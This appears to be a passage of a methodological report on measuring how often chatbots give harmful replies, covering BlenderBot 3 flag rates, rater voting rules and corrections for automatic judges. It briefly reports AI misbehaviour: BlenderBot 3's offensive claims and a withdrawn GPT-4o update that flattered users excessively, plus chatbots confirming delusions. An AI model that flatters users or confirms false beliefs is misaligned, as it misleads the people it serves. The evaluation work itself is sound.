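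Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two figures besides the average: the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts, and the share it solves every time. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. For a chatbot, the share of harmful requests it refuses every time is a better measure of how it responds to a user who keeps asking than its average refusal rate.

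### The same words, the same rates or the same conclusion

Since replies vary, an evaluator has to decide whether a repeat of her test should produce the same words, the same rates within a stated margin, or the same conclusion. Suppose one team finds that 4% of 1,000 replies are inappropriate, and another team later finds 7%. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so the rates disagree. The second result is still consistent with a conclusion that the rate is below 10%, but it contradicts a conclusion that the rate is below 5%. The first team should therefore state its conclusion before anyone repeats the test.

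The standard vocabulary for repeating a test describes who repeats it and with what equipment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, calls a result repeatable when the same team gets it again with the same setup. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and replicated when a different team obtains it with materials it developed independently. ACM previously used these last two terms the other way round, so readers of older papers should check which meaning the writer intended.

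None of these terms requires identical output. ACM's definitions require agreement "with stated precision". An earlier version of its rules, *Artifact Review and Badging*, explains that differences should stay within an acceptable tolerance and not change a paper's main claims. A team that says it has "reproduced" a chatbot test therefore needs to state which results agreed and how closely.

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) found that the field was far from a consensus on how to define or measure reproducibility, and that views were moving further apart. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites Cohen and colleagues, who distinguish between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. It also reports that Belz and colleagues analysed 34 attempts to repeat a study under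 the same conditions, and that a quarter of the deviations were larger than 5%.

Tests that rely on human raters are harder to repeat, because the raters can change as well as the chatbot. Belz and three co-authors published *Non-repeatable experiments and non-reproducible results* in 2023. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists that paper and another by Belz from the same year, whose title gives unresponsive authors and experimental flaws as obstacles to checking earlier work. Such problems led to ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations, as *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) describes. Shimorina and Belz had already created a datasheet for recording the details of a human evaluation, which is cited in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021).

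For a chatbot, each aim needs different records:

| What should agree | Records needed | Can an outsider achieve it with a closed, changing service? |
|---|---|---|
| The words | The complete state, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), the software version, the chip type and the batch size | No |
| The rates | The prompts, number of replies per prompt, settings, dates, model version, raw replies and rating instructions | Usually only while the same version is available |
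| The conclusion | All the records for the rates, plus the claim and its margin, written down in advance | Yes, but a failure is hard to interpret |

An evaluator testing a closed service can realistically aim to reproduce the same rates over a short period and the same conclusion over a longer one. If another team reaches a different conclusion six months later, the first test may have been wrong, or the provider may have changed the chatbot without announcing it. The teams can tell which only by rerunning the test on a snapshot or a dated version that is still available.

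The saved replies are still useful after the provider has withdrawn the chatbot. A second team can rate them again with the same instructions and check whether the new ratings match the original ones. If they do, the original team measured those replies reliably. The new ratings can't show how the current chatbot would respond.

### When to add prompts and when to add repeats

An evaluator with time to collect 2,000 replies could send 2,000 different prompts once each, or 200 prompts ten times each. To compare these plans, she needs to separate two kinds of variation. Suppose an acceptable reply scores 1 and an unacceptable one 0. A question about soup might get an acceptable reply every time, and a question about an ethnic stereotype only half the time. The difference between the two questions' average scores contributes to the variance between prompts, B, and the changes in score when the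 second question is repeated contribute to the variance within prompts, W.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine. Averaging k replies to the same prompt reduces that prompt's random variance from W to W/k but leaves B untouched. Averaging over n independently chosen prompts then divides everything by n:

Variance of the mean score = B/n + W/(nk)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. The table uses B = 0.04 and W = 0.12, which could describe a chatbot whose replies are acceptable 80% of the time.

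| Prompts (n) | Replies per prompt (k) | Total replies | Standard error, percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 |

With 200 prompts, the standard error never falls below 1.4 points, however many times the evaluator repeats them, because repeats do not reduce B/n. New prompts reduce both terms, but repeats may still be worthwhile when good prompts take a lot of time or money to write.

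The correct standard error in this example is 1.6 points. A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 replies to 200 prompts as 2,000 independent observations, which would give 0.9. Treating related prompts as independent also understates the error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it. An evaluator likewise learns less from ten messages in one conversation, or ten rewordings of one question, than from ten unrelated prompts.

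Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the limit. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the uncertainty is the same as before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

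Many benchmark reports give the standard deviation between complete runs, which leaves out the variation between prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against using this standard deviation as the only measure of uncertainty. On the 50 computer tasks, for example, Astra fully completed 42 in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so repeating the runs changed little. But if the 50 tasks are a random sample of a larger group, the choice of tasks alone gives the average completion rate a standard error of nearly 5 points.

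Repeats are more useful when an evaluator compares two versions on the same prompts. A hard prompt is often hard for both versions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of the variance between prompts. Wang found that most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from the randomness of the replies. For a typical pair of models on a test of 164 programming problems, he estimates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator compares only the overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

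The formula also assumes that the replies to a prompt vary independently. Ten replies collected within a minute may all come from the same type of chip under the same load. Yuan and colleagues found that differences between setups can persist in averages over many runs. Spreading the repeats over a day would capture more of this variation, but over a month the provider would be more likely to change the chatbot partway through.

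### The offensive replies that journalists posted

Single replies from BlenderBot 3 revealed problems within days of its launch. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described screenshots posted in that period by Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In some, the bot claimed that Donald Trump was still president, and in another it appeared to say that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Other users posted conversations in which the bot claimed to be a Christian or asked for offensive jokes.

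The bot also contradicted itself. Meyer collected its descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which included "a good businessman" and "a bad person", and joked that the answer depended on who was asking. The user may have made a difference, because the bot's replies depended on earlier messages, stored notes and search results, but the descriptions could also have differed by chance. The quoted replies alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

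A screenshot can be edited, and it can leave out earlier messages in which the user told the bot what to say. A complete server log avoids both problems. It contains the whole conversation, any memories and search results that reached the model, the version and the time. With such a log, one reply proves that the chatbot can produce that output under those conditions, which disproves any claim that it never does.

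A single reply can't show how often a chatbot gives replies like it. Journalists and users post the replies that shock them and rarely mention the hundreds of dull ones, so nobody knows the total number of replies. The number of screenshots also depends on how many people were looking and how widely others shared them. The screenshots therefore did not contradict Meta's reported flag rate of 0.11%, which allows for far more offensive replies than the handful that made the news.

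Failing to reproduce a posted reply usually proves little. Suppose a prompt has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a certain offensive answer. The chance that 20 attempts all miss it is (499/500)²⁰, or about 96%. A company that tried the prompt 20 times would almost certainly fail to reproduce the answer even if the posted screenshot was genuine. But if 5,000 people sent that prompt, ten of them on average would see the answer.

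If a chatbot gives an offensive reply in about 1 of every 500 attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,500 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 20 independent attempts produce no offensive reply, the 95% upper limit on its probability is still about 14%. After 1,500 attempts without one, the limit falls to about 0.2%. These limits apply only to the conditions she tested. If the original user's chatbot had stored notes that hers lacks, she could miss the cause even after 1,500 attempts.

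A posted reply is most useful as the starting point for a test. The evaluator restores as much of the original state as she can, sends the same message many times, and counts every reply that makes the same offensive claim, whatever the wording. She then tries related questions, since a bot that repeats one stereotype may repeat others. Outside researchers could run this test on BlenderBot 3's published weights, but they could not restore the web as it was in August 2022. The bot's claim that Trump was still president might have come from an outdated page in its search results or from its training. With a log of the search results, researchers could test both explanations by running the prompt with and without those pages.

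## Working out what a flag rate measures

Unlike a handful of screenshots, a flag rate is based on a known total number of replies, but it can understate how often a chatbot gives offensive ones. Users flagged about 0.10% of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate, while independent raters judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. The steps between a bad reply and a recorded flag explain much of the gap.

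### From a bad reply to a recorded flag

A bad reply raises the flag rate only if it passes the safety filter and the user then notices it, objects to it, reports it and picks the right reason. Each step excludes some bad replies from the count.

Besides the classifier, Meta's filter used a list of keywords and fixed messages for topics such as self-harm and covid. It also checked users' messages, and the bot changed the subject if one looked unsafe. The flag rate therefore describes the model and the filter together. This is useful for knowing what users see, but a developer can lower the rate by tightening the filter, even if the model's unfiltered replies are as rude as before.

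A user who is shown a reply can still miss the problem in it. She may skim a long answer and overlook an insult in the last sentence, or read a false claim about an ethnic group and believe it.

Users who do notice an offensive reply may not object, because some of them asked for it. Someone who has spent ten minutes trying to make the bot insult a politician will be pleased when it does, and the people the insult would offend are usually not in the conversation.

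Even a user who objects may not bother to click. Only 19% of the conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed contain a thumbs up or down.

Finally, she has to choose "rude or inappropriate" from the menu. If the bot claims that an ethnic group secretly controls the banks, "nonsensical or incorrect" fits equally well. Users gave other reasons for disliking 53,526 replies. If one in twenty of those was also offensive, users filed about 2,700 offensive replies under other reasons, more than the 2,272 that the paper reports as flagged for being inappropriate. YouTube gets round this problem by having reviewers check a flagged video against all of the site's rules, whichever reason the user gave, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

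Flags can also be wrong. A user may click the wrong icon, or flag a reply as inappropriate because she disagrees with it. Groups of users can flag things in bulk, so Google excludes suspicious or exceptionally high volumes of flags from its published totals.

These losses and errors combine as follows:

Flag rate = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-flag rate

Here h is the share of all replies that are inappropriate, recall is the share of those that users flag, and the false-flag rate is the share of acceptable replies that users flag. The evaluator knows only the left side. If there are no false flags, a flag rate of 0.1% could mean that 1% of replies are inappropriate and users flag a tenth of them, or that 0.2% are inappropriate and users flag half of them.

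### Why the flag rate stayed flat when the replies got worse

Recall can differ between groups of users. Xu and colleagues used the safety classifier to divide the BlenderBot 3 conversations into adversarial and standard ones. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier had marked more than 5% of its messages as unsafe, because the user was probably provoking the bot or sending it abuse.

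| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations | All conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bot replies | 1,962,639 | 799,604 | 2,762,243 |
| Flag rate (inappropriate) | 0.099% | 0.104% | 0.10% |
| Annotated rate (inappropriate) | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Annotated rate divided by flag rate | 6 | 23 | 11 |

The annotated rate is four times as high in adversarial conversations as in other conversations, but the flag rate is nearly the same. Adversarial conversations contain 29% of the replies and about 62% of those the raters judged inappropriate, but only 30% of the flags. The paper gives the annotated rate for adversarial conversations as 2.2% in its text and 2.4% in its table, and either figure is consistent with the overall rate of 1.1%.

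The researchers acknowledge that the 5% threshold is rather arbitrary, so they repeated the comparison with other thresholds. At a threshold of 2%, the annotated rate was 0.3% in standard conversations and 1.9% in adversarial ones, while the flag rates were 0.097% and 0.103%. A threshold of 1% gave almost the same result.

Use of the other feedback buttons helps explain why the flag rate stayed flat. In adversarial conversations, users flagged a third fewer replies as nonsensical (0.77%, down from 1.15%), although the raters found more nonsense there (7.6%, up from 5.3%). Users also gave far fewer likes. People who were provoking the bot apparently used the buttons less in general, which offset the increase in offensive replies.

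An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by looking at what users complain about instead of how often they complain, but this measure understates the change between standard and adversarial conversations. Flags for inappropriate replies rose from about 4% of all dislikes to 6%, while the inappropriate share of the replies that the raters judged bad rose from about 4% to more than 10%.

The factor of 11 also won't hold for every future flag rate, because it depends on the mix of users. It was 6 for standard conversations and 23 for adversarial ones. That mix changed around the launch. Xu and colleagues report that people who arrived earlier, through a small advertising campaign, had far fewer adversarial conversations than those who came after the press coverage. The announced flag rate fell from 0.16% to 0.11% across this change, so the annotated rate could have risen over the same days.

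Low participation explains only part of the gap between flags and ratings. Suppose the 31% of users who gave feedback received 31% of the replies, and that inappropriate replies were as common for them as for everyone else. All the flags came from this group, so its flag rate would be 0.10% divided by 0.31, or about 0.32%. This is still less than a third of the annotated rate. The group's real flag rate is probably even lower, because people who chat for longer have more chances to click, so the group probably received more than 31% of the replies.

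The same calculation for the 19% of conversations with feedback gives 0.53%, assuming they were of average length. So even in conversations where people used the feedback buttons, about half or more of the inappropriate replies seem to have gone unflagged.

### How many inappropriate replies users caught

To estimate recall directly, an evaluator needs the number of inappropriate replies and how many of those users flagged. At a rate of 1.1%, about 30,400 of the 2,762,243 replies were inappropriate. Xu and colleagues had raters read all 2,272 replies that they list as flagged for being inappropriate. The raters judged 45.8% of them good and the rest, about 1,230, bad. Recall is therefore about 4% (1,230 / 30,400). Precision, the share of these flagged replies that the raters also judged bad, was 54%.

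The 4% is a rough estimate, for several reasons:

- **Sampling error.** The annotated rate comes from a sample of roughly 6,000 bot replies, so it rests on fewer than 70 inappropriate ones. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.4%, which puts recall somewhere between 3% and 5%. The similarity of replies within a conversation widens this range further.
- **A broad definition of "bad".** The raters may have judged some of the 1,230 replies bad because they were nonsense. If so, users caught fewer inappropriate replies than the calculation suggests.
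- **One reason per reply.** The raters' reasons add up to the total share of bad replies, so each reply seems to have only one. A reply that was both offensive and nonsensical could have ended up under "nonsensical", which would make the 1.1% too low and the recall estimate too high.
- **Missing flags.** The 2,272 replies are 0.08% of the total, while the published rate of 0.10% implies about 2,780. The counts for the other kinds of feedback are also low, and all the groups together fall 17,165 replies short of the total. The researchers may have removed some replies before the rating. With 2,780 flags and the same precision, recall would be 5%.

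The raters could also have been wrong to call some of the flagged replies good. But even if all 2,780 flags were correct, recall would be only about 9%. Counting every thumbs down as a catch, whatever the reason, would raise recall further by an unknown amount. Xu and colleagues have released the conversations, flags and ratings, so another team could settle several of these points by counting.

Recall also differed between the two groups of conversations, at about 9% in standard ones and 2% in adversarial ones. These estimates combine the published flag rates with the raters' judgment that 56% of flagged replies in standard conversations and 50% in adversarial ones were bad. Users were less likely to report inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations, which contained most of them.

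### What flags are good for

A recall of 4% makes flags a poor way to count bad replies, but they are still useful for finding them. The raters judged 54% of the flagged replies bad, compared with 17.5% of those without feedback and 10% of those that users liked. If annotators label 1.1% of replies inappropriate, a developer has to read about 9,100 randomly chosen replies to find 100 inappropriate ones. If half of the flagged replies that raters called bad were inappropriate rather than nonsensical, she would need to read only about 370 flagged replies to find as many. The flags also cost her almost nothing to collect.

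Flags come from the people in the conversation, who may understand it better than a rater can. In remarks on its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), Meta explained that outsiders often can't tell bullying from a light-hearted joke without knowing the people involved, so it sometimes requires a report from the person affected before it removes a post. Raters can face the same problem with a chatbot that has memory. If a user told the bot last week about her eating disorder, its joke about her dinner today could be cruel, but a rater who sees only today's conversation would probably call it harmless. Some of the flagged replies that raters judged good may be cases like this.

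Users can also report problems that nobody has thought of, whereas a classifier mostly finds the kinds of failure in its training data. Meta said it tested the bot on real people partly because such harms are unexpected.

None of this lets a developer count the bad replies that users didn't flag. Social networks have the same problem with content that their moderation misses. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that, of the hate speech the company removed, its systems once found only 23.6% before anyone reported it, and later more than 97%. Meta pointed out that this percentage doesn't show what the company is missing. The denominator includes only hate speech that somebody found, so a post that nobody found can't lower the percentage.

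Google's *Transparency Report* has a similar breakdown for YouTube. In one quarter, users were the first to detect 266,797 of the 9,456,987 videos that YouTube removed, or 2.8%. This isn't the users' recall either, because automated systems often find a video before anyone has had a chance to report it, and nobody knows how many videos both missed.

### Rating the flagged replies and a sample of the rest

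An evaluator can measure the missing part by having raters read replies that nobody flagged. She can do it in four steps:

1. Take every flagged reply from the period and a random sample of the unflagged ones.
2. Mix the two groups and hide the flags, so that the raters don't know which replies users complained about. Show each reply with the conversation that led to it.
3. For each group, multiply the share of replies that the raters judge inappropriate by the number of replies in the whole group.
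4. Add the two results and divide by the total number of replies.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies and users flag 1,000 of them. Raters judge 500 of the flagged replies inappropriate, along with 50 in a random sample of 5,000 unflagged ones. Those 50 are 1% of the sample, so the 999,000 unflagged replies contain about 9,990 inappropriate ones. The annotated rate is 10,490 in a million, or 1.05%, and recall is 500 out of 10,490, or 4.8%. Allowing for sampling error, recall lies between about 3.7% and 6.2%.

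The weighting in the third step can change the estimate considerably. Xu and colleagues had raters read 15,844 bot replies, grouped by the feedback that users had given. In the pooled ratings, 29% of the replies were bad. However, replies flagged as inappropriate made up 14% of that pool and only 0.08% of the replies in the deployment. Weighting each group by its share of the deployment lowers the figure to 18%, close to the 16.9% the researchers report for bot replies overall.

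In the invented example, almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies. Reading more flagged replies would not help, because there are so few. A classifier can make the sample more efficient by first sorting the unflagged replies by risk. Suppose it gives 2% of them a high risk score, and that 30% of these are inappropriate, against 0.3% of the others. A simple random sample of 4,000 unflagged replies would estimate their overall rate of about 0.9% with a standard error of 0.15 points. If the raters instead read 600 high-risk replies and 3,400 others, and the evaluator weights the results, the standard error falls to 0.10 points. A simple random sample would need about 9,000 replies to match that. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since humans still rate replies from both groups.

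Large social networks already publish rates based on random samples. Meta's measure, prevalence, is the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all content views. A prevalence of 0.20% for nudity would mean that 20 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the nudity rules. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate.

| | Meta's prevalence | YouTube's violative view rate |
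|---|---|---|
| What it samples | Views of content on Facebook or Instagram | Views of videos |
| What counts as bad | Content that breaks the rules on one subject, with a separate figure for each | Videos that break any Community Guideline, except those on spam |
| What it leaves out | Private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, among others | Livestreams, unless they later become ordinary videos |
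| How it shows uncertainty | A 95% range, or only an upper limit if violations are very rare | A 95% interval that ignores errors by the raters |

Meta also uses the sorting method for some violations, sampling more heavily where it expects to find them. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned, Barnett (2021) called the approach "thoroughly sensible" for YouTube's measure.

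Both companies count views because one post can reach a million people or nobody. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so counting replies gives nearly the same result as counting views. Privacy is a harder problem, because raters may be able to read only the conversations that users agree to share. BlenderBot 3 users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. If people who sent abuse did this more often than others, the raters saw too few of the worst conversations.

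These rates can also change when the content does not. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company improved its reviewers' training and procedures. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that the violative view rate rose slightly after YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. An evaluator who changes the instructions or the raters can measure this effect by having some old replies re-rated.

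### One vote or two

Raters disagree about borderline replies, so an evaluator needs a rule for combining their votes. The two BlenderBot 3 papers both used three raters per reply but combined their votes differently. In the technical report at launch, Meta counted a reply as disliked if any rater disliked it. For the later figures, including the 1.1%, Xu and colleagues used the majority vote.

The choice can change the rate several times over. Imagine 1,000 replies, of which 10 are so offensive that every rater marks them. Another 50 are borderline, and each rater has a 30% chance of marking any one of them. The other 940 are harmless, but each rater marks 1% of them by mistake. If the raters work independently, the same votes produce these averages:

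| Rule | Clearly offensive | Borderline | Harmless | Annotated rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any of three raters | 10 | 32.9 | 27.9 | 7.1% |
| At least two of three | 10 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 2.1% |
| All three | 10 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.1% |

The "any of three" rule catches most borderline replies, but it also counts nearly every reply that a single rater flags by mistake. Adding a fourth rater would raise the flag rate even if the replies stayed the same. The majority rule removes most of those mistakes, along with many replies that offended one person for good reason. For example, if only one of the three raters belongs to the group that a joke is about, the other two can outvote her.

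Under the "any of three" rule, Meta found that raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Under the majority rule, raters in the later study agreed with about 51% of dislikes (weighting the reasons by how often users gave them) and 90% of likes. The majority rule is a stricter standard for calling a reply bad, so it should lower agreement with dislikes and raise agreement with likes. But the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference, because the earlier figures come from a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the bot and from different users.

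Meta's prevalence measure uses a form of majority vote. Two people may review a sample, and if they disagree, a third decides. This gives the same result as asking three people every time, but the third reads only the disputed cases.

An evaluator should publish the rule along with the rate and keep each rater's vote. Anyone who prefers a different rule can then recalculate the rate without paying for new ratings.

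### Correcting an automatic judge

Human ratings are too expensive to cover every reply, so developers increasingly use an automatic judge. This can be a classifier, like the one in BlenderBot 3's filter, or a language model with written instructions. A judge can label millions of replies, which makes sampling error small but doesn't reduce systematic error. If the judge flags too many harmless replies, labeling more replies won't correct the flag rate.

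Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of inappropriate replies that the judge marks, which is the same thing as its recall. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unmarked. If h is again the true share of inappropriate replies, the share that the judge marks, p, is:

p = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for h gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way for language models:

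h = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge marks 2.0% of replies and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 replies, about 127 are inappropriate, and the judge catches 101 of them. It also wrongly marks 1% of the 9,873 acceptable replies, or 99, so about half of the replies it marks are acceptable.

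When bad replies are rare, the corrected rate depends mainly on the specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall to 0.6%, and at 99.5% it would rise to 1.9%. Raising or lowering the sensitivity by ten points would only change the corrected rate to 1.1% or 1.4%. An evaluator needs human ratings of about 1,500 acceptable replies to estimate a specificity of 99% to within half a point.

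She estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, replies that both humans and the judge have rated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval, and proposes a way to divide the calibration ratings that narrows the interval. The interval has to reflect uncertainty in those two estimates as well as in the share of marked replies.

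*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of correcting a rate for a model's errors. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. Humans had labelled 164 pairs for calibration. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 others (96.8% specificity). To obtain an interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate each time. An evaluator of a chatbot could resample whole conversations in the same way, which would account for the similarity between replies in one conversation.

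Those error rates would make rarer events hard to measure. If 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies were inappropriate, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would mark about 4.1% of all replies, and more than three quarters of the marked replies would be false alarms. With only 94 negative examples for calibration, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, so the corrected rate would be almost meaningless.

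The correction also becomes unstable if the judge is weak. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is zero for a judge that guesses, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore applies the formula only to a judge that marks a larger share of bad replies than of good ones. User flags meet this condition, but with a sensitivity of 4% the denominator is only about 0.04.

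*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers PPI++, a method that starts from the human ratings instead:

h = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the calibration set)

Suppose that humans find 1.2% of the calibration replies inappropriate. The judge marks 1.8% of those replies and 2.0% of the full set, which suggests that the calibration set happened to contain slightly too few bad replies. The method multiplies this difference by λ, a number chosen to reduce the variance, and adds the result to the human rate. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 1.3%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to zero, leaving the human rate almost unchanged. The calibration set has to represent the replies being measured, so the evaluator can't take it from a different chatbot.

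The Rogan–Gladen correction appears more flexible because an evaluator can in principle measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this works only if those rates are the same for each model. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier shows how badly that assumption can fail. Xu and colleagues measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The classifier scored between 80 and 94 on four public test sets, but only 51 on messages from the deployment.

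One reason is that the classifier had already filtered the deployment, so the easy cases were gone. The users' messages also differed from those in the public sets, three of which came from paid workers and the fourth from Wikipedia discussions. After the researchers trained a new version on rated messages from the deployment, its score on deployment messages rose to 98. Its scores on most of the public sets stayed about the same, but its score on one collection of adversarial messages fell from 86 to 79.

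Suppose an evaluator assumes a sensitivity of 80%, based on public tests, but the judge catches only 40% of the bad replies that get past the filter. If the judge marks 1.5% of replies and has a specificity of 99%, she will report a corrected rate of 0.6% when the true rate is 1.3%. A calibration set drawn from flagged replies could also make her corrected rate too low, since the offences that users report may be the easiest for a judge to recognize.

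A filter and a judge built on similar models can also miss the same things. Meta now uses language models for both jobs. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits them with closing gaps in enforcement and lowering the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. In March, Meta had announced that AI tools would also help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If the measuring model misses the same posts as the enforcing model, measured prevalence will fall more than actual prevalence. Human ratings of a random sample of posts, including those both models passed, would reveal the difference.

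For a learning chatbot, the evaluator has to repeat this check after updates. A new version may give fewer crude insults and more polite replies that contain an offensive assumption. A judge calibrated on the old version would catch fewer of the offensive replies, so the corrected rate would fall even if the new version was just as offensive.

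## Judging harm that nobody flags

An evaluator with enough human ratings could measure a chatbot's rate of inappropriate replies almost perfectly and still not know how much harm the chatbot does. A crude joke and instructions for self-harm each count as one reply. The rate doesn't show who received the replies or whether the same person received many. It also misses some harmful replies because the user likes them and a rater who reads them one at a time sees nothing wrong.

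### Weighing severity

Suppose two chatbots each give 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 (1%) are inappropriate. The evaluator sorts the inappropriate replies into three kinds and weights each kind by the harm it is likely to do.

| Kind of reply | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rude remark | 1 | 700 | 980 |
| Slur against a group | 10 | 300 | 0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
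| Total weighted harm | | 3,700 | 20,980 |

By this measure, B does almost six times as much harm as A. But if the evaluator had given self-harm instructions a weight of 100, B's total would be 2,980, lower than A's. The two totals are equal at a weight of 136, and further testing cannot determine whether the right weight is above or below that.

The weights also depend on who is reading. Instructions for self-harm may not affect a journalist testing the bot, but could kill someone in a crisis. Most of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate replies came in adversarial conversations, so many of them probably did less harm than they would have elsewhere. That is only a guess, though, since a person who sends a chatbot abuse may also be in distress.

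The developer usually sets the scale for rating harm, and it benefits from a low total. Users, clinicians and the groups that the bot insults could each justify a different scale. Experts disagree even on the simpler question of whether a reply is desirable. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations and agreed on that question 71 to 77% of the time.

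Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use four levels of severity instead of numerical weights. On their scale for distorted beliefs, a chatbot that leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected is a mild case, and one that confirms a delusion is severe. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 applied the scale, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test with only four levels, because a severe case rated moderate still counts as a success. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the same kind of mistake in ChatGPT's filters. When they failed to block content they should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

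An evaluator can publish her weights and the number of replies at each level. This won't settle the dispute, but it lets readers who disagree with her weights work out their own totals.

### From replies to conversations and people

BlenderBot 3 gave about 12 replies per conversation, and raters judged 1.1% of its replies inappropriate. If every reply carried the same independent risk, the chance that all 12 were acceptable would be 0.989¹², or about 88%. About 12% of conversations, or one in eight, would contain at least one inappropriate reply.

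Bad replies tend to cluster, however, because a user who has steered the bot into one offensive joke will often get another. The same number of bad replies is then concentrated in fewer conversations. There are 12 × 1.1%, or 0.132, inappropriate replies per conversation on average, regardless of how they are distributed. Dividing this by the average number in an affected conversation gives the share of conversations affected, which is 6.6% if that number is two and 3.3% if it is four.

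The published figures show only some of this clustering. Xu and colleagues give separate rates of inappropriate replies and separate lengths for standard and adversarial conversations. If we again assume independence within each kind, about 7% of standard conversations and 28% of adversarial ones would contain an inappropriate reply. The overall share is still about 12%, but adversarial conversations, a quarter of the total, make up 60% of those affected. Any clustering within the two groups would lower the overall share further. Measuring it would require raters to read whole conversations, but the raters in that study judged individual messages.

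Concentrating harmful replies on one user can make things better or worse, depending on the harm. A fourth insult probably adds little if the user is trying to collect insults, but a user who is coming to believe that the police are following him may be damaged more by the fourth confirmation than by the first.

A rate per user also needs a fixed time period. Under the same assumption of independence, a person who has ten conversations of 12 replies has a 73% chance of getting at least one inappropriate reply, so the share of users affected will be higher over a month than over a week even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

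### Harms that users welcome

A user who believes a chatbot's wrong advice about their medicine has no reason to flag it, and a user it calls a genius may well click the thumbs up. This problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much.

Sharma and colleagues looked for harms of this sort in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team studied three harms: the user comes to believe something false, lets the chatbot make her moral judgments for her, or lets it make decisions that ought to reflect her own values. A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each harm.

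To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on the four-level scale and wrote descriptions, which the researchers grouped into anonymous summaries. The first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the resulting rates are probably a little low.

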